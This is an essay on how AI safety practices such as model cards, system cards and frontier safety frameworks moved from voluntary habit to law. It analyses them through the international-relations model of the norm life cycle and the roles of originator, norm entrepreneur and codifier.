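# Who Proposes and Who Binds: AI Safety Practices and the Norm Life Cycle

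## The norm life cycle and the two roles of proposing and binding

AI safety practices are the steps that companies take to find, limit and disclose the risks of the AI systems they build. Many began as voluntary habits, and governments have since turned several into legal duties. Documentation is one of the older examples. In 2019 researchers, most of them at Google, proposed that whoever releases a trained model should release a short document called a model card with it, though no law required one. Since then the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of powerful models to disclose comparable information. Governor JB Pritzker signed the newest of these, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and legislators had modelled it on bills in California and New York, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs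 landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

This makes it hard to say who produced the safeguard, since the researchers could not compel anybody and the legislators did not invent the document.

The question has no good answer as long as "produced" covers inventing a practice, persuading people to accept it and enforcing it. A model from international relations separates some of these steps. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, calls it the norm life cycle: a norm emerges, spreads quickly once enough actors hold it, and becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone argues about it. The article became a standard reference, and by April 2024 the citation registry Crossref had counted 3,578 works citing it. It is about states, with women's suffrage and the laws of war as its main cases,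 so applying the model to AI companies takes some adjustment.

### Documents, norms and roles

A model card is a short, structured document that describes a trained model's uses, performance and limits. It covers the model itself rather than any product a company later builds around it.

A system card is a document that a developer releases with a deployed AI system to describe the safety tests the developer ran and the mitigations it added. The "system" includes the model and the filters and usage rules around it. Some system cards are more than a hundred pages long.

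A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its strongest models. It applies across releases and sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework, and American legislators often call it a "safety and security protocol".

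Producing any of these documents can be merely a habit. It becomes a norm when people think a certain kind of actor *ought* to do it. Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) compares this with an earlier definition by Jepperson, Wendt and Katzenstein, collective expectations about proper behaviour for a given identity, and criticises scholars for now rarely defining the term. Both definitions include the parts that matter for AI, an identity and a judgement about what behaviour suits it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Finnemore and Sikkink quote, gave norms the generic form "Good people do X in situations A, B, C". The AI version would be something like "responsible frontier developers publish a system card when they release a model". If a developer released a model without a card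 and nobody objected, there was probably no such norm.

Different actors can then fill three roles. An originator first sets out a safeguard for AI in a form others can follow. A norm entrepreneur works to persuade others that responsible actors ought to adopt the practice. A codifier turns the practice into a binding rule, or extends it to actors who had not chosen it. One person or body may hold several of these roles, and a codifier may do a fair amount of design while drafting a law. Only "norm entrepreneur" is Finnemore and Sikkink's term. They had less need of an originator because people could demand votes for women without a template, whereas somebody has to work out the technical design of a model card before anyone can campaign for it.

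### How a norm emerges

In the first stage, the actors are norm entrepreneurs and the mechanism is persuasion. Finnemore and Sikkink's clearest example is Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and became convinced that armies should treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders who regarded captured medical personnel as spoils of war. New norms always compete with older ones, so entrepreneurs spend much of their effort on framing, or choosing words that change how people see an issue. Campaigners against "female circumcision" drew little attention while the name led people to compare it with male circumcision, which many societies value. They gained supporters after renaming the practice "female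 genital mutilation" and tying it to violence against women.

Finnemore and Sikkink write that norm entrepreneurs are moved by empathy, altruism and "ideational commitment", meaning belief in the values behind the norm. They add that entrepreneurs often act on a redefined idea of their own interest. Suffragists, for example, worked for women's political interests, but on an understanding of those interests that most women in the world did not yet share.

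Entrepreneurs also need an organizational platform to work from. Some build one for the purpose, as the founders of Greenpeace did. Others work inside a standing organisation, whose other business then shapes the norm. At the World Bank, staff economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits, and so could not justify the projects as good economics. A platform also determines what tools an entrepreneur has. The World Bank has money and leverage over weak states, while a network of campaign groups facing a powerful state can only persuade. The same applies to AI, where a norm entrepreneur may work for a company, a university institute or a government office, and each employer has its own reasons to prefer one version of a safeguard to another.

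### Tipping, cascade and internalization

The first stage ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Empirical studies suggest that tipping rarely happens before one-third of the states in the system have adopted it, though Finnemore and Sikkink call this a tentative hypothesis. They add that no one has explained theoretically why norms tip or how to predict when and where they will.

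Which states adopt a norm also matters. A state is critical if the norm's purpose would fail without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to a landmine ban, but France and Britain were because they produced them. Their decision in mid-1997 to support the ban may well have helped to set off the rush of support that followed. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the landmine ban did even though the United States refused to support the treaty.

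The norm cascade begins after the tipping point, when states adopt the norm faster and without a movement at home demanding it. Finnemore and Sikkink reject the word "contagion" for this as too passive. They attribute it to socialization, in which states that already hold the norm, international organisations and campaign networks praise states that comply and censure those that do not, sometimes with material sanctions as well. The Red Cross did this after the first Geneva Convention by helping states teach their soldiers the new rules and by publicising violations. Late adopters have different motives from the pioneers. They want to belong and to be seen as legitimate by other states and their own citizens, and their leaders want others to think well of them. By this stage, enough states have adopted the norm to change what it means to be a proper state, or a proper liberal or European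 one.

In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and conform almost automatically. Few people today discuss whether women should vote, for example. Professions do much to internalize norms, because training teaches doctors, lawyers or economists what to value as well as what to know. Repetition also helps. An internalized norm is powerful but hard to notice, since nobody bothers to defend it. Many norms never reach this stage. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the temperance campaign failed to reach a tipping point, though many of its organisers had also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

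### The evidence from suffrage and landmines

The first stage took more than eighty years for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink count from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in New York State, to 1930, by which time twenty states had given women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, so the rate rose from roughly one state every four years before the tipping point to more than two a year after it. Before 1930, countries adopted women's suffrage only under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries adopted it without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted the norm first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, so great powers did not impose it.

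These figures come from a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, which covers 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. Its authors found that national political and organisational factors lost influence over the century while international links gained it. The comparison of speeds is a little less clean than it looks. Some of the later adopters were new states writing a first constitution, and no government there had to change its mind. (One could reply that copying the standard constitution is just what a cascade would look like.)

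The political scientist Dawn Langan Teele offers a rival account that gives more weight to votes than to norms. She argues that in a plurality of cases, those where suffrage came gradually, politicians who faced competition backed reform when they expected women to support their party. The movement still mattered in her account, because it gave politicians information and an existing organisation for mobilising the new voters. The electoral and norm-based explanations can both be true of the same country. But Teele's account is a reason not to assume that everyone who adopts a norm has come to believe in it, and that caution applies at least as much to companies.

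The landmine ban moved much faster. Finnemore and Sikkink report that 60 states, about one-third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and that in December 1997 "124 states ratified the Ottawa land mine treaty". The second claim is wrong, because the treaty only opened for signature that December. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 122 states signed at Ottawa on 3 and 4 December, and the treaty entered into force only on 1 March 1999. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* of anti-personnel mines, lists 123 signatures dated that month and three ratifications, by Canada, Ireland and Mauritius. The Arms Control Association's report from the time, *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, lists the same three. The figure of 124 is therefore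 about right as a count of signatures.

The slip matters because a signature endorses a treaty, whereas ratification binds the state to it. In the cascade of 1997, states endorsed the treaty, but they became bound to it later and at different times. France, Germany and Britain ratified in July 1998. Poland signed in December 1997 and ratified fifteen years later. The Marshall Islands signed the same week as Poland and ratified in March 2025. Some states have since withdrawn. According to Verdragenbank, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Tonga and Lebanon acceded in 2025 and 2026.

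Even the date of the tipping point depends on which act one counts. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that a treaty's entry into force can serve as a proxy for critical mass. The landmine treaty got the 40 ratifications it needed for that in September 1998, more than a year after May 1997, when they place the tipping point. Their one-third figure also counts states that had changed their law in the case of suffrage, but states that had only declared support in the case of landmines. Anyone applying the fraction to AI companies would first have to decide whether signing a pledge is enough.

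### Norms without behaviour, and rules before or after the cascade

Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because it would be circular to infer the norm from compliance and then use it to explain compliance. They look for justifications instead, since people who recognise a norm explain themselves when they break it, and those explanations leave a record. Their example is the American position on landmines, which the Arms Control Association's report shows in detail. The United States did not sign at Ottawa, but it gave reasons, which a government that saw nothing wrong with mines would not have needed to do. Its representative, Karl Inderfurth, told the conference that the United States would be in a position to sign if it found alternatives to the mines in Korea and to an anti-tank system that contained anti-personnel munitions.

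The same test works for AI developers, who publish a great deal about their own practices. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes coding the direction of each change across successive versions of scaling policies, preparedness frameworks and model cards, then comparing the changes with competitive events and safety incidents. The proposal has no results yet. It would also track mostly what companies commit to, so a researcher looking for evidence of a norm would need their reasons as well. A company that releases a model without a system card and apologises for the delay has shown that it knows the norm. Once a law punishes the omission, publishing the card on time is much weaker evidence of a norm, because a company might do it only to avoid a fine.

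Finnemore and Sikkink use "institutionalization" for the step at which a norm enters specific rules, such as laws, and organisations. They argue that most norms need institutionalization before they can tip, because written rules define what counts as a violation and give supporters procedures for coordinating disapproval. But they do not consider it a necessary condition, and say it may come after a cascade has started. Their counterexample is women's suffrage. The first intergovernmental body on women's issues, the Inter-American Commission of Women, dates from 1928 and covered only the Americas, yet the norm cascaded in much the same way in Latin America as in regions with no similar body.

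In AI, a codifier therefore has no fixed place in the sequence. A legislature may write into law what most developers already do, or it may require something that few have tried. For each safeguard, we have to use the dates to determine which happened.

### Companies in place of states

Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms also worked outside relations between countries. They took the phrase "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and they cite Lawrence Lessig's study of how Southern gentlemen in the United States stopped duelling. In a footnote, they mention campaigners who took their complaint about clamshell containers directly to McDonald's rather than through a state. Still, several things change when the adopters are AI companies.

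Far fewer companies than states could adopt a norm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the number of companies developing frontier AI at "only a handful". One-third of 180 states is 60 separate decisions, but one-third of six companies is only two, so a tipping point is hard to tell from two firms happening to do the same thing. Almost every frontier firm is also critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because a single strong developer outside the norm could defeat its purpose.

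Companies also have no electorate, so some other group, perhaps employees, must fill the role that domestic movements play in the first stage. *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies*, a forum post, suggests that outside pressure gives safety-minded staff leverage to push for change from within. Customers and investors may also play a part, which makes it harder to separate a company's desire for esteem from its desire for sales. That is not much of a problem for Finnemore and Sikkink, who accept that following a norm can be self-interested.

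The largest difference between companies and states is that companies are subject to legislatures. A statute binds every developer within its scope, willing or not, whereas a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, which is why the United States could stay out of the landmine ban. States institutionalize a norm by binding themselves, but an outside body can impose one on companies, which is why the codifier has a separate name. The codifier is not fully independent of the companies, because they can lobby over the text. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine approaches to frontier AI by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding U.S. state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

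Legislatures adopt norms too. When Illinois follows California and New York, a norm about what a responsible state does may be spreading among lawmakers, alongside the norm among developers. The two norms could easily spread at different speeds.

### Timeline

CSIS gives the dates for 2024 and 2025.

- **January 2019:** Margaret Mitchell and colleagues present the paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*.
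- **March 2023:** OpenAI publishes a system card for its model GPT-4.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first responsible scaling policy.
- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, linked to a summit in Seoul.
- **June 2024:** The European Union enacts the AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes S.B. 1047, a frontier AI bill.
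- **June 2025:** The experts whom Newsom commissioned after the veto publish the California Report on Frontier AI Policy.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- **July 2026:** Pritzker signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in Illinois.

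## What counts as originating a safeguard

Whether Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues originated the release documents that developers such as OpenAI now call "system cards" depends on what "first" means. Their model cards have the earliest date in the timeline, but they were not the first to propose a standard document for AI. At least four other groups did so in 2018, for datasets or for whole AI services. Mitchell's group also did not coin the term "system card".

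### Five ways of being first

The broadest way to originate a safeguard is to be the first to have the general idea, in this case that whoever makes something should hand over a standard record of its uses, tests and limits. The claim fails if an older document in any field did the same job. Hardly anyone can make this claim, because an older field nearly always had such a document.

Someone else may then apply the idea to AI. The test here compares the dates of the earliest proposals for AI. For research papers, the date that counts is when the first draft became public, which can be months before the conference.

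An originator has to carry the idea over to AI and specify the practice so that others can copy it. Specifying it takes more work. A developer should be able to produce the document from the text alone. A list of headings helps, and a filled-in example helps more.

The first use of a safeguard's name is easy to date but also easy to misinterpret. A term's meaning can change when it moves from one kind of document to another, so one also has to check that the earliest use meant what the term means now.

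The last test is whether a developer has published the document for a real product that people could use at the time. Imaginary examples fail, and so do documents that outsiders write afterwards.

### The documentation papers of 2018

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, posted as a draft on 23 March 2018, that every dataset should come with a document explaining how it was made and what it is suitable for. They took the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They also drew a parallel with medicine, where trials with too narrow a range of participants had led to drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for people of some ages, sexes and races.

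"Datasheets for Datasets" provides a template of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It includes completed datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. Product teams at two large American technology companies also received the questions. The teams tended to avoid questions about legal and ethical considerations when these had their own section, so the published template drops that section and spreads such questions across the others.

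Gebru and colleagues have a weaker claim to the name. They cite a 2006 geoscience abstract called "DataSheets: Making Geoscience Data Easier to Find and Use", and they acknowledge that medicine and information science already had practices for describing data.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, cover language datasets. Gebru and colleagues cite them for the point that the native language or social background of the people labelling a text can matter. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), which proposes a research method that uses data statements, credits them with reducing "emergent bias", which appears when people use a system in a setting its builders did not plan for. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) says data statements are meant to appear in most writing on language technology, including the documentation of finished systems. It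 also mentions Sarah Holland and colleagues' dataset nutrition label of May 2018, which borrowed the idea of a short standard label from food packaging.

Arnold and most of the co-authors worked at IBM Research, and they proposed a document about a finished AI service. A service may chain several models together, as a speech translator does, while the customer sees only the output. They argued that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe, and that unsafe components might still be combined into a safe system, so documenting single datasets or models would not be enough. Their FactSheet has five groups of items: purpose, basic performance, safety, security, and lineage, which is a record of versions and data sources. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states, usually based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard.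 They also surveyed bond ratings, environmental impact statements and safety rules for children's toys.

IBM's two sample FactSheets describe imaginary services, a fingerprint checker and a tool for finding trending topics, so they fail the real-product test. IBM has a stronger claim on timing because it posted the first version of its FactSheets paper in August 2018, two months before model cards appeared, as Arnold and colleagues point out in a later version. That later version also cites model cards, so the August date shows that IBM was first with the idea of a declaration about AI services, but not necessarily with every item on the list.

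### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, dealt with what lies between the dataset and the service, the trained model. Eight of the nine authors had Google addresses, and one of the eight was Timnit Gebru, who had also led the datasheets paper. Gebru and colleagues later described model cards as follow-up work to datasheets. A card was supposed to run to one or two pages and to have nine sections:

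| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, estimates of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any preprocessing |
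| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise at least the distribution over groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, threats to life or safety, mitigations, possible harms, especially fraught uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, advice to users |

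Mitchell and colleagues accepted that training data might be proprietary, and wrote that a model card should not force a company to reveal its training techniques. They were much firmer about wanting results broken down by group, and this demand shapes most of the template. A developer should report, for example, how the model performs for women and men, for older and younger people, and for combinations such as older women.

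They use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain the need for combinations of traits, such as race and gender. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of a job even though the hiring figures for women and for Black people each looked acceptable.

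Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1998 U.S. Food and Drug Administration rule requiring clinical trial results by age, race and gender as a precedent for reporting by group. A regulator had therefore bound drug companies to this practice twenty years before anyone proposed model cards as a voluntary practice for AI developers. They credit other parts of the card to less binding precedents: electronics datasheets, the TRIPOD reporting statement for medical prediction models, and the warning labels on food and toys, which inspired the entry for out-of-scope uses.

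The first of their two worked examples is a detector of smiles, which they tested on photographs of celebrities. The card gives four error rates for two age groups, two genders and the combinations of these. One is the false discovery rate,

FP / (FP + TP),

where FP is the number of faces that the detector wrongly labels as smiling and TP the number that it rightly labels as smiling. The rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and it was much higher for older men than for any other group. Another is the false negative rate,

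FN / (FN + TP),

where FN is the number of smiling faces that the detector misses. This was higher for men as a whole. A single accuracy figure for everybody would have hidden both problems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all the rates, because people disagree about which error is worse. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about the faces it misses, whereas the people under surveillance would rather it raised fewer false alarms.

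The paper's second example is a card for the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, which people were already using. The company Jigsaw developed the classifier in 2017 to estimate whether readers would find a comment toxic. The test set consists of template sentences with different identity terms swapped in, to compare how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments for each term. The first version did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while the fifth performed much more evenly across terms. This card comes close to passing the real-product test, but it appeared as a demonstration in a research paper, after some users had already found the problem.

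Mitchell and colleagues' paper on model cards easily meets the specification criterion, because someone outside the team could fill in the nine sections. Many have tried. *AI System Disclosures*, from NTIA, the U.S. government's telecommunications agency, notes that developers often say their cards follow the paper, though the cards vary a good deal in breadth and depth.

### Two documents called "system card"

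The earliest clear use of "system card" for AI is in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, which Meta published on 22 February 2022. In it, Procope, Cheema and colleagues call system cards "our proposal". They list the earlier schemes they knew of, including datasheets, data statements, nutrition labels, FactSheets and model cards, but no system cards. Unless an older use turns up, they coined the term.

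They meant an explanation of how a product works. Their card opens with a diagram of all the models and other components in a system, links to a model card for each model, and then follows an example input through the whole system. They went beyond model cards for much the same reason as IBM. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), a post from the following day, gives the example of an image classifier that might help remove harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another. The post announced a pilot card for ranking posts in the Instagram feed, written for ordinary users as well as experts. The design did not include safety testing, and Procope and colleagues left fairness and robustness for later work.

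OpenAI's first document of this kind, "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations", followed in April 2022 with the limited preview of its image generator DALL·E 2. "System card" appears in the name of the file, which the *DALL·E 3 System Card* later linked to. By March 2023 the term was in the title of the *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI was not claiming to have invented the form, since a footnote in that card says that the document takes inspiration from "the concepts of model cards and system cards". OpenAI repeated this credit in the DALL·E 3 card and in the *GPT-4V System Card* (2023).

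OpenAI's GPT-4 system card changed what the word "system" covered. Meta uses the word for a set of models that work together to produce something like a feed. A footnote in the GPT-4 card explains that OpenAI's "system" includes safeguards outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Meta's card helps users understand why they see a particular post, while OpenAI's describes the harm people might do with the model and the steps the company has taken against it.

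Both meanings are still in use. Meta later published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram, and it still calls its *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, a system card. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a third meaning, proposed by Furkan Gursoy and Ioannis Kakadiaris, in which "System Cards" are visual summaries of an audit. So Meta gets credit for the name, but OpenAI originated the kind of document that frontier developers publish under it.

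### From fairness to dangerous capabilities

The DALL·E 2 document is about halfway between the old subject and the new. *Incident 179* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, summarises the risks the developers named, which range from disinformation and explicit content to gender and racial bias. The developers also worried about their effect on other companies. A Vox article in the database quotes their warning that even a harmless preview could "motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

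A year later OpenAI listed twelve areas of risk for GPT-4, including weapons, cybersecurity, influence operations and "risky emergent behaviors". It brought in more than fifty outside experts to examine them, many for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system do harm. Red teamers put the same questions about unconventional weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. They also found that its answers were often too vague or too wrong to use. Security specialists reported that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks on them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a separate organisation, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet.

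Fairness shrank to one area of the twelve, under the heading "harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service". OpenAI tested mainly for stereotypes and demeaning content. It wrote that anyone using GPT-4 to allocate jobs or other resources would need to evaluate its performance across groups carefully, and noted that its policies banned some such uses, including high-risk government decisions. This evaluation is what Mitchell and colleagues had wanted from the developer. The treatment of toxicity shows how much had changed. Their example card compared results for one identity term after another, whereas OpenAI gave a single overall figure: GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. (The comparison is a little unfair, since Perspective classifies comments and GPT-4 writes text.)

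The technology is probably part of the reason. A smile detector detects only whether a face is smiling, so researchers can count its mistakes for each group, but a language model can write almost anything, so its developer has to consider what people might get it to write. OpenAI also chose what to test. It acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", so different experts might have produced a different card.

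The newer subject persists in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Its introduction describes what the company's new image model can do and then turns directly to the "safety stack", the layers of protection around the model.

### How much of today's card the 2019 authors originated

Mitchell and colleagues left room for this material. Under ethical considerations, they told developers to describe mitigations and to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm was and how severe it would be. They also expected people to adapt the template. One could therefore read the GPT-4 card as a very long ethical considerations section.

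That reading gives Mitchell and colleagues too much credit, because they asked developers to describe risks and did not ask them to run tests for dangerous abilities. The ethics section of their smile detector's card has two short sentences, which note that the photographs show celebrities and that no new information was inferred about them. They mention "adversarial testing" only near the end of the paper, alongside third-party audits, as a tool that could supplement a card. Today the results of such testing fill much of a system card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) was still proposing to recast the ethics section in terms of trustworthiness and risk management, which suggests that the original wording had not adequately covered them.

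"Model Cards for Model Reporting" has its strongest claim to originating the release document itself. It proposed that developers publish, alongside a trained model, what the model is and isn't for, how it performed in which tests, and where it is likely to fail. All of this survives in some form in later system cards, and OpenAI acknowledges the influence. Gebru and colleagues had brought the datasheet to machine learning seven months earlier, though for data. IBM has the better claim to originating documentation of the whole service, and it also included safety and security among its main headings, which the model card did not.

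The safety tests came from elsewhere. Red teaming is an older practice in computer security, and OpenAI noted that it used the term somewhat differently. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company has had outsiders red-team its frontier models since it launched DALL·E 2 in 2022. That makes OpenAI the first of these groups to publish such tests with a real product. ARC deserves some of the credit for the self-copying test.

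But OpenAI published an example rather than a template. The GPT-4 card has no list of questions for other developers to answer, and OpenAI wrote that its twelve areas overlapped and were not meant as an optimal classification. Another company could imitate the card but would have to decide for itself which tests a card must contain.

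## Who persuades others to adopt a safeguard

People can campaign for a practice without inventing any part of it. Anti-smoking campaigners in Harlem put up subway posters of a skeleton resembling the Marlboro man, lighting a cigarette for a Black child. The caption read, "They used to make us pick it. Now they want us to smoke it." Over about a decade, smoking among Black teenagers in the United States fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier rate, while among white teenagers it hardly changed. Cass Sunstein (1996) suggests in *Social Norms and Social Roles* that the campaign may explain part of the difference. The campaigners tried to change how smoking looked to other people and had no technique to offer.

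Inventors can also publish a safeguard without campaigning for it. IBM's researchers published a complete FactSheet template in 2018, but a rival company had little reason to fill one in until somebody persuaded it that responsible companies do so.

### Rule creators and rule enforcers

Sunstein introduced the term "norm entrepreneurs" for "people interested in changing social norms". He thought they could succeed quickly because people often hide what they think. If a norm makes dissent embarrassing, it can seem widely supported even when few people believe in it. When an entrepreneur speaks out, each person who follows makes dissent easier for the next, until those who keep to the old norm face disapproval instead. Sunstein's examples include the attack on apartheid and the fall of Communism.

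Finnemore and Sikkink borrowed the term "norm entrepreneur", but the entrepreneurs they describe often have a harder task, because they must change minds as well as give people courage. Most women, for example, did not secretly agree with the first suffragists. In AI, the two tasks call for different campaigns. If the heads of several companies privately want limits but fear moving first, a campaigner mostly has to show each of them that the others agree. If they don't want limits, the campaigner has to convince them.

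In *Outsiders* (1963), the sociologist Howard Becker had earlier distinguished moral entrepreneurs who create rules from those who enforce them. His typical rule creator is the "crusading reformer". The encyclopedia entry *norm entrepreneur* on doc.surf explains that this reformer cares about the content of rules because some evil "profoundly disturbs him". Police officers are the standard enforcers. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015), a study of the officers who monitor cannabis shops in Rotterdam, summarises Becker's view that enforcers are less naive and more pragmatic than reformers.

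Becker also noticed that reformers care more about ends than means, and often leave experts to draft the law. This observation separates persuasion from codification more clearly than his two labels do. A codifier may draft a statute without the reformer's zeal and leave a different agency to enforce it.

The roles can overlap, though. In Becker's main case, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, an enforcement agency, campaigned for the American marijuana law of 1937. Lawmakers can persuade as well, according to *Lawmakers as Norm Entrepreneurs*, by Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, which considers how a law can produce a social norm where none existed. Pozen (2008) observes that scholars' definitions make Martin Luther King a social, policy, norm and moral entrepreneur all at once. It is therefore safer to apply the labels to acts than to people. Drafting a template and lobbying a rival company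 to use it are different acts, even when the same person does both.

### Policy entrepreneurs and epistemic communities

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) for people who invest time, money and reputation in getting a proposal adopted. They keep a solution ready and wait to push it through until a "policy window" opens, when a problem has attracted attention and the politics are favourable.

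Kingdon's policy entrepreneur needs a decision from a government, while Sunstein's norm entrepreneur needs a community to change its view of proper conduct, which no single vote can achieve. The same person may want both. A lobbyist who got a legislature to require safety frameworks would have succeeded as a policy entrepreneur, but not as a norm entrepreneur if every developer thought the frameworks pointless.

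Peter Haas uses "epistemic community" to mean a network of experts whose influence comes from their recognised knowledge. Its members share beliefs about causes and how to test claims, along with some values and policy aims. Finnemore and Sikkink cite his study of the Mediterranean cleanup, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and then staff them with like-minded ecologists.

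Experts of this kind often promote norms, so the boundary is not sharp. But Finnemore and Sikkink write that norm campaigners ultimately aim to challenge whether something is good or appropriate, rather than whether it is true. Evaluators who report that a model can find software vulnerabilities contribute expertise. If they add that no responsible company would release such a model without stronger security, they are also promoting a norm. A company could accept the first claim and still reject the second.

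### Whether a company can be a norm entrepreneur

The motives that Finnemore and Sikkink list, such as ideational commitment and altruism, do not fit companies well. Altruism in their sense means acting to benefit others even at the risk of significant harm to oneself. A company's staff can have such motives, but the company usually must also consider its investors and competitors.

The list may partly reflect the choice of cases. Carmen Wunderlich argues, according to the doc.surf entry, that research is biased towards "feel-good" norm entrepreneurs. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves point out that nobody promotes a norm they consider bad, and that slaveholders believed slavery was appropriate. If the concept covers people with repugnant aims, a profit motive should not exclude companies.

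Annegret Flohr and colleagues argued in *The Role of Business in Global Governance: Corporations as Norm-Entrepreneurs* (2010) that companies can also be norm entrepreneurs. The best-known example since then is Microsoft. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on civilians and companies. The name drew on the prestige of the treaty that Henry Dunant had promoted. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising among other things not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses.

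Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato analysed Microsoft as a norm entrepreneur in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (2018). Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez, in *Big Tech Hits the Diplomatic Circuit* (2020), examined the Tech Accord as both norm entrepreneurship and policy advocacy. Both descriptions seem fair. Microsoft was not acting purely out of altruism, because governments that exploit flaws in Windows harm its customers and its reputation. An outsider cannot easily distinguish belief in the norm from good marketing.

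The last motive on Finnemore and Sikkink's list, a redefined idea of one's own interest, fits best. The Red Cross told generals that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims, and Microsoft could tell governments that they too depended on the software they were attacking. So a company with a commercial stake can be a norm entrepreneur, provided it is really trying to change what others consider proper.

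A company's stake still affects which norm it promotes. A company gives up little by campaigning for a rule that binds somebody else, and the Digital Geneva Convention would mainly have bound states. The Tech Accord required more of its promoters, since the signatories gave up a possible line of work. When an AI company proposes a rule, one should therefore check whether the rule would bind that company, and whether the company follows it while rivals do not.

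### How frontier safety frameworks spread

AI companies and governments were discussing voluntary rules before any company had a framework. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international inspection agency for the most powerful AI. They suggested that companies could first voluntarily adopt "elements of what such an agency might one day require", and that individual countries could then implement them. The same month, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several companies and institutes argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training and release.

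On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to red-team their models, protect the models' weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and publish reports on capabilities and limits. They did not promise to stop if they found any particular result. The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

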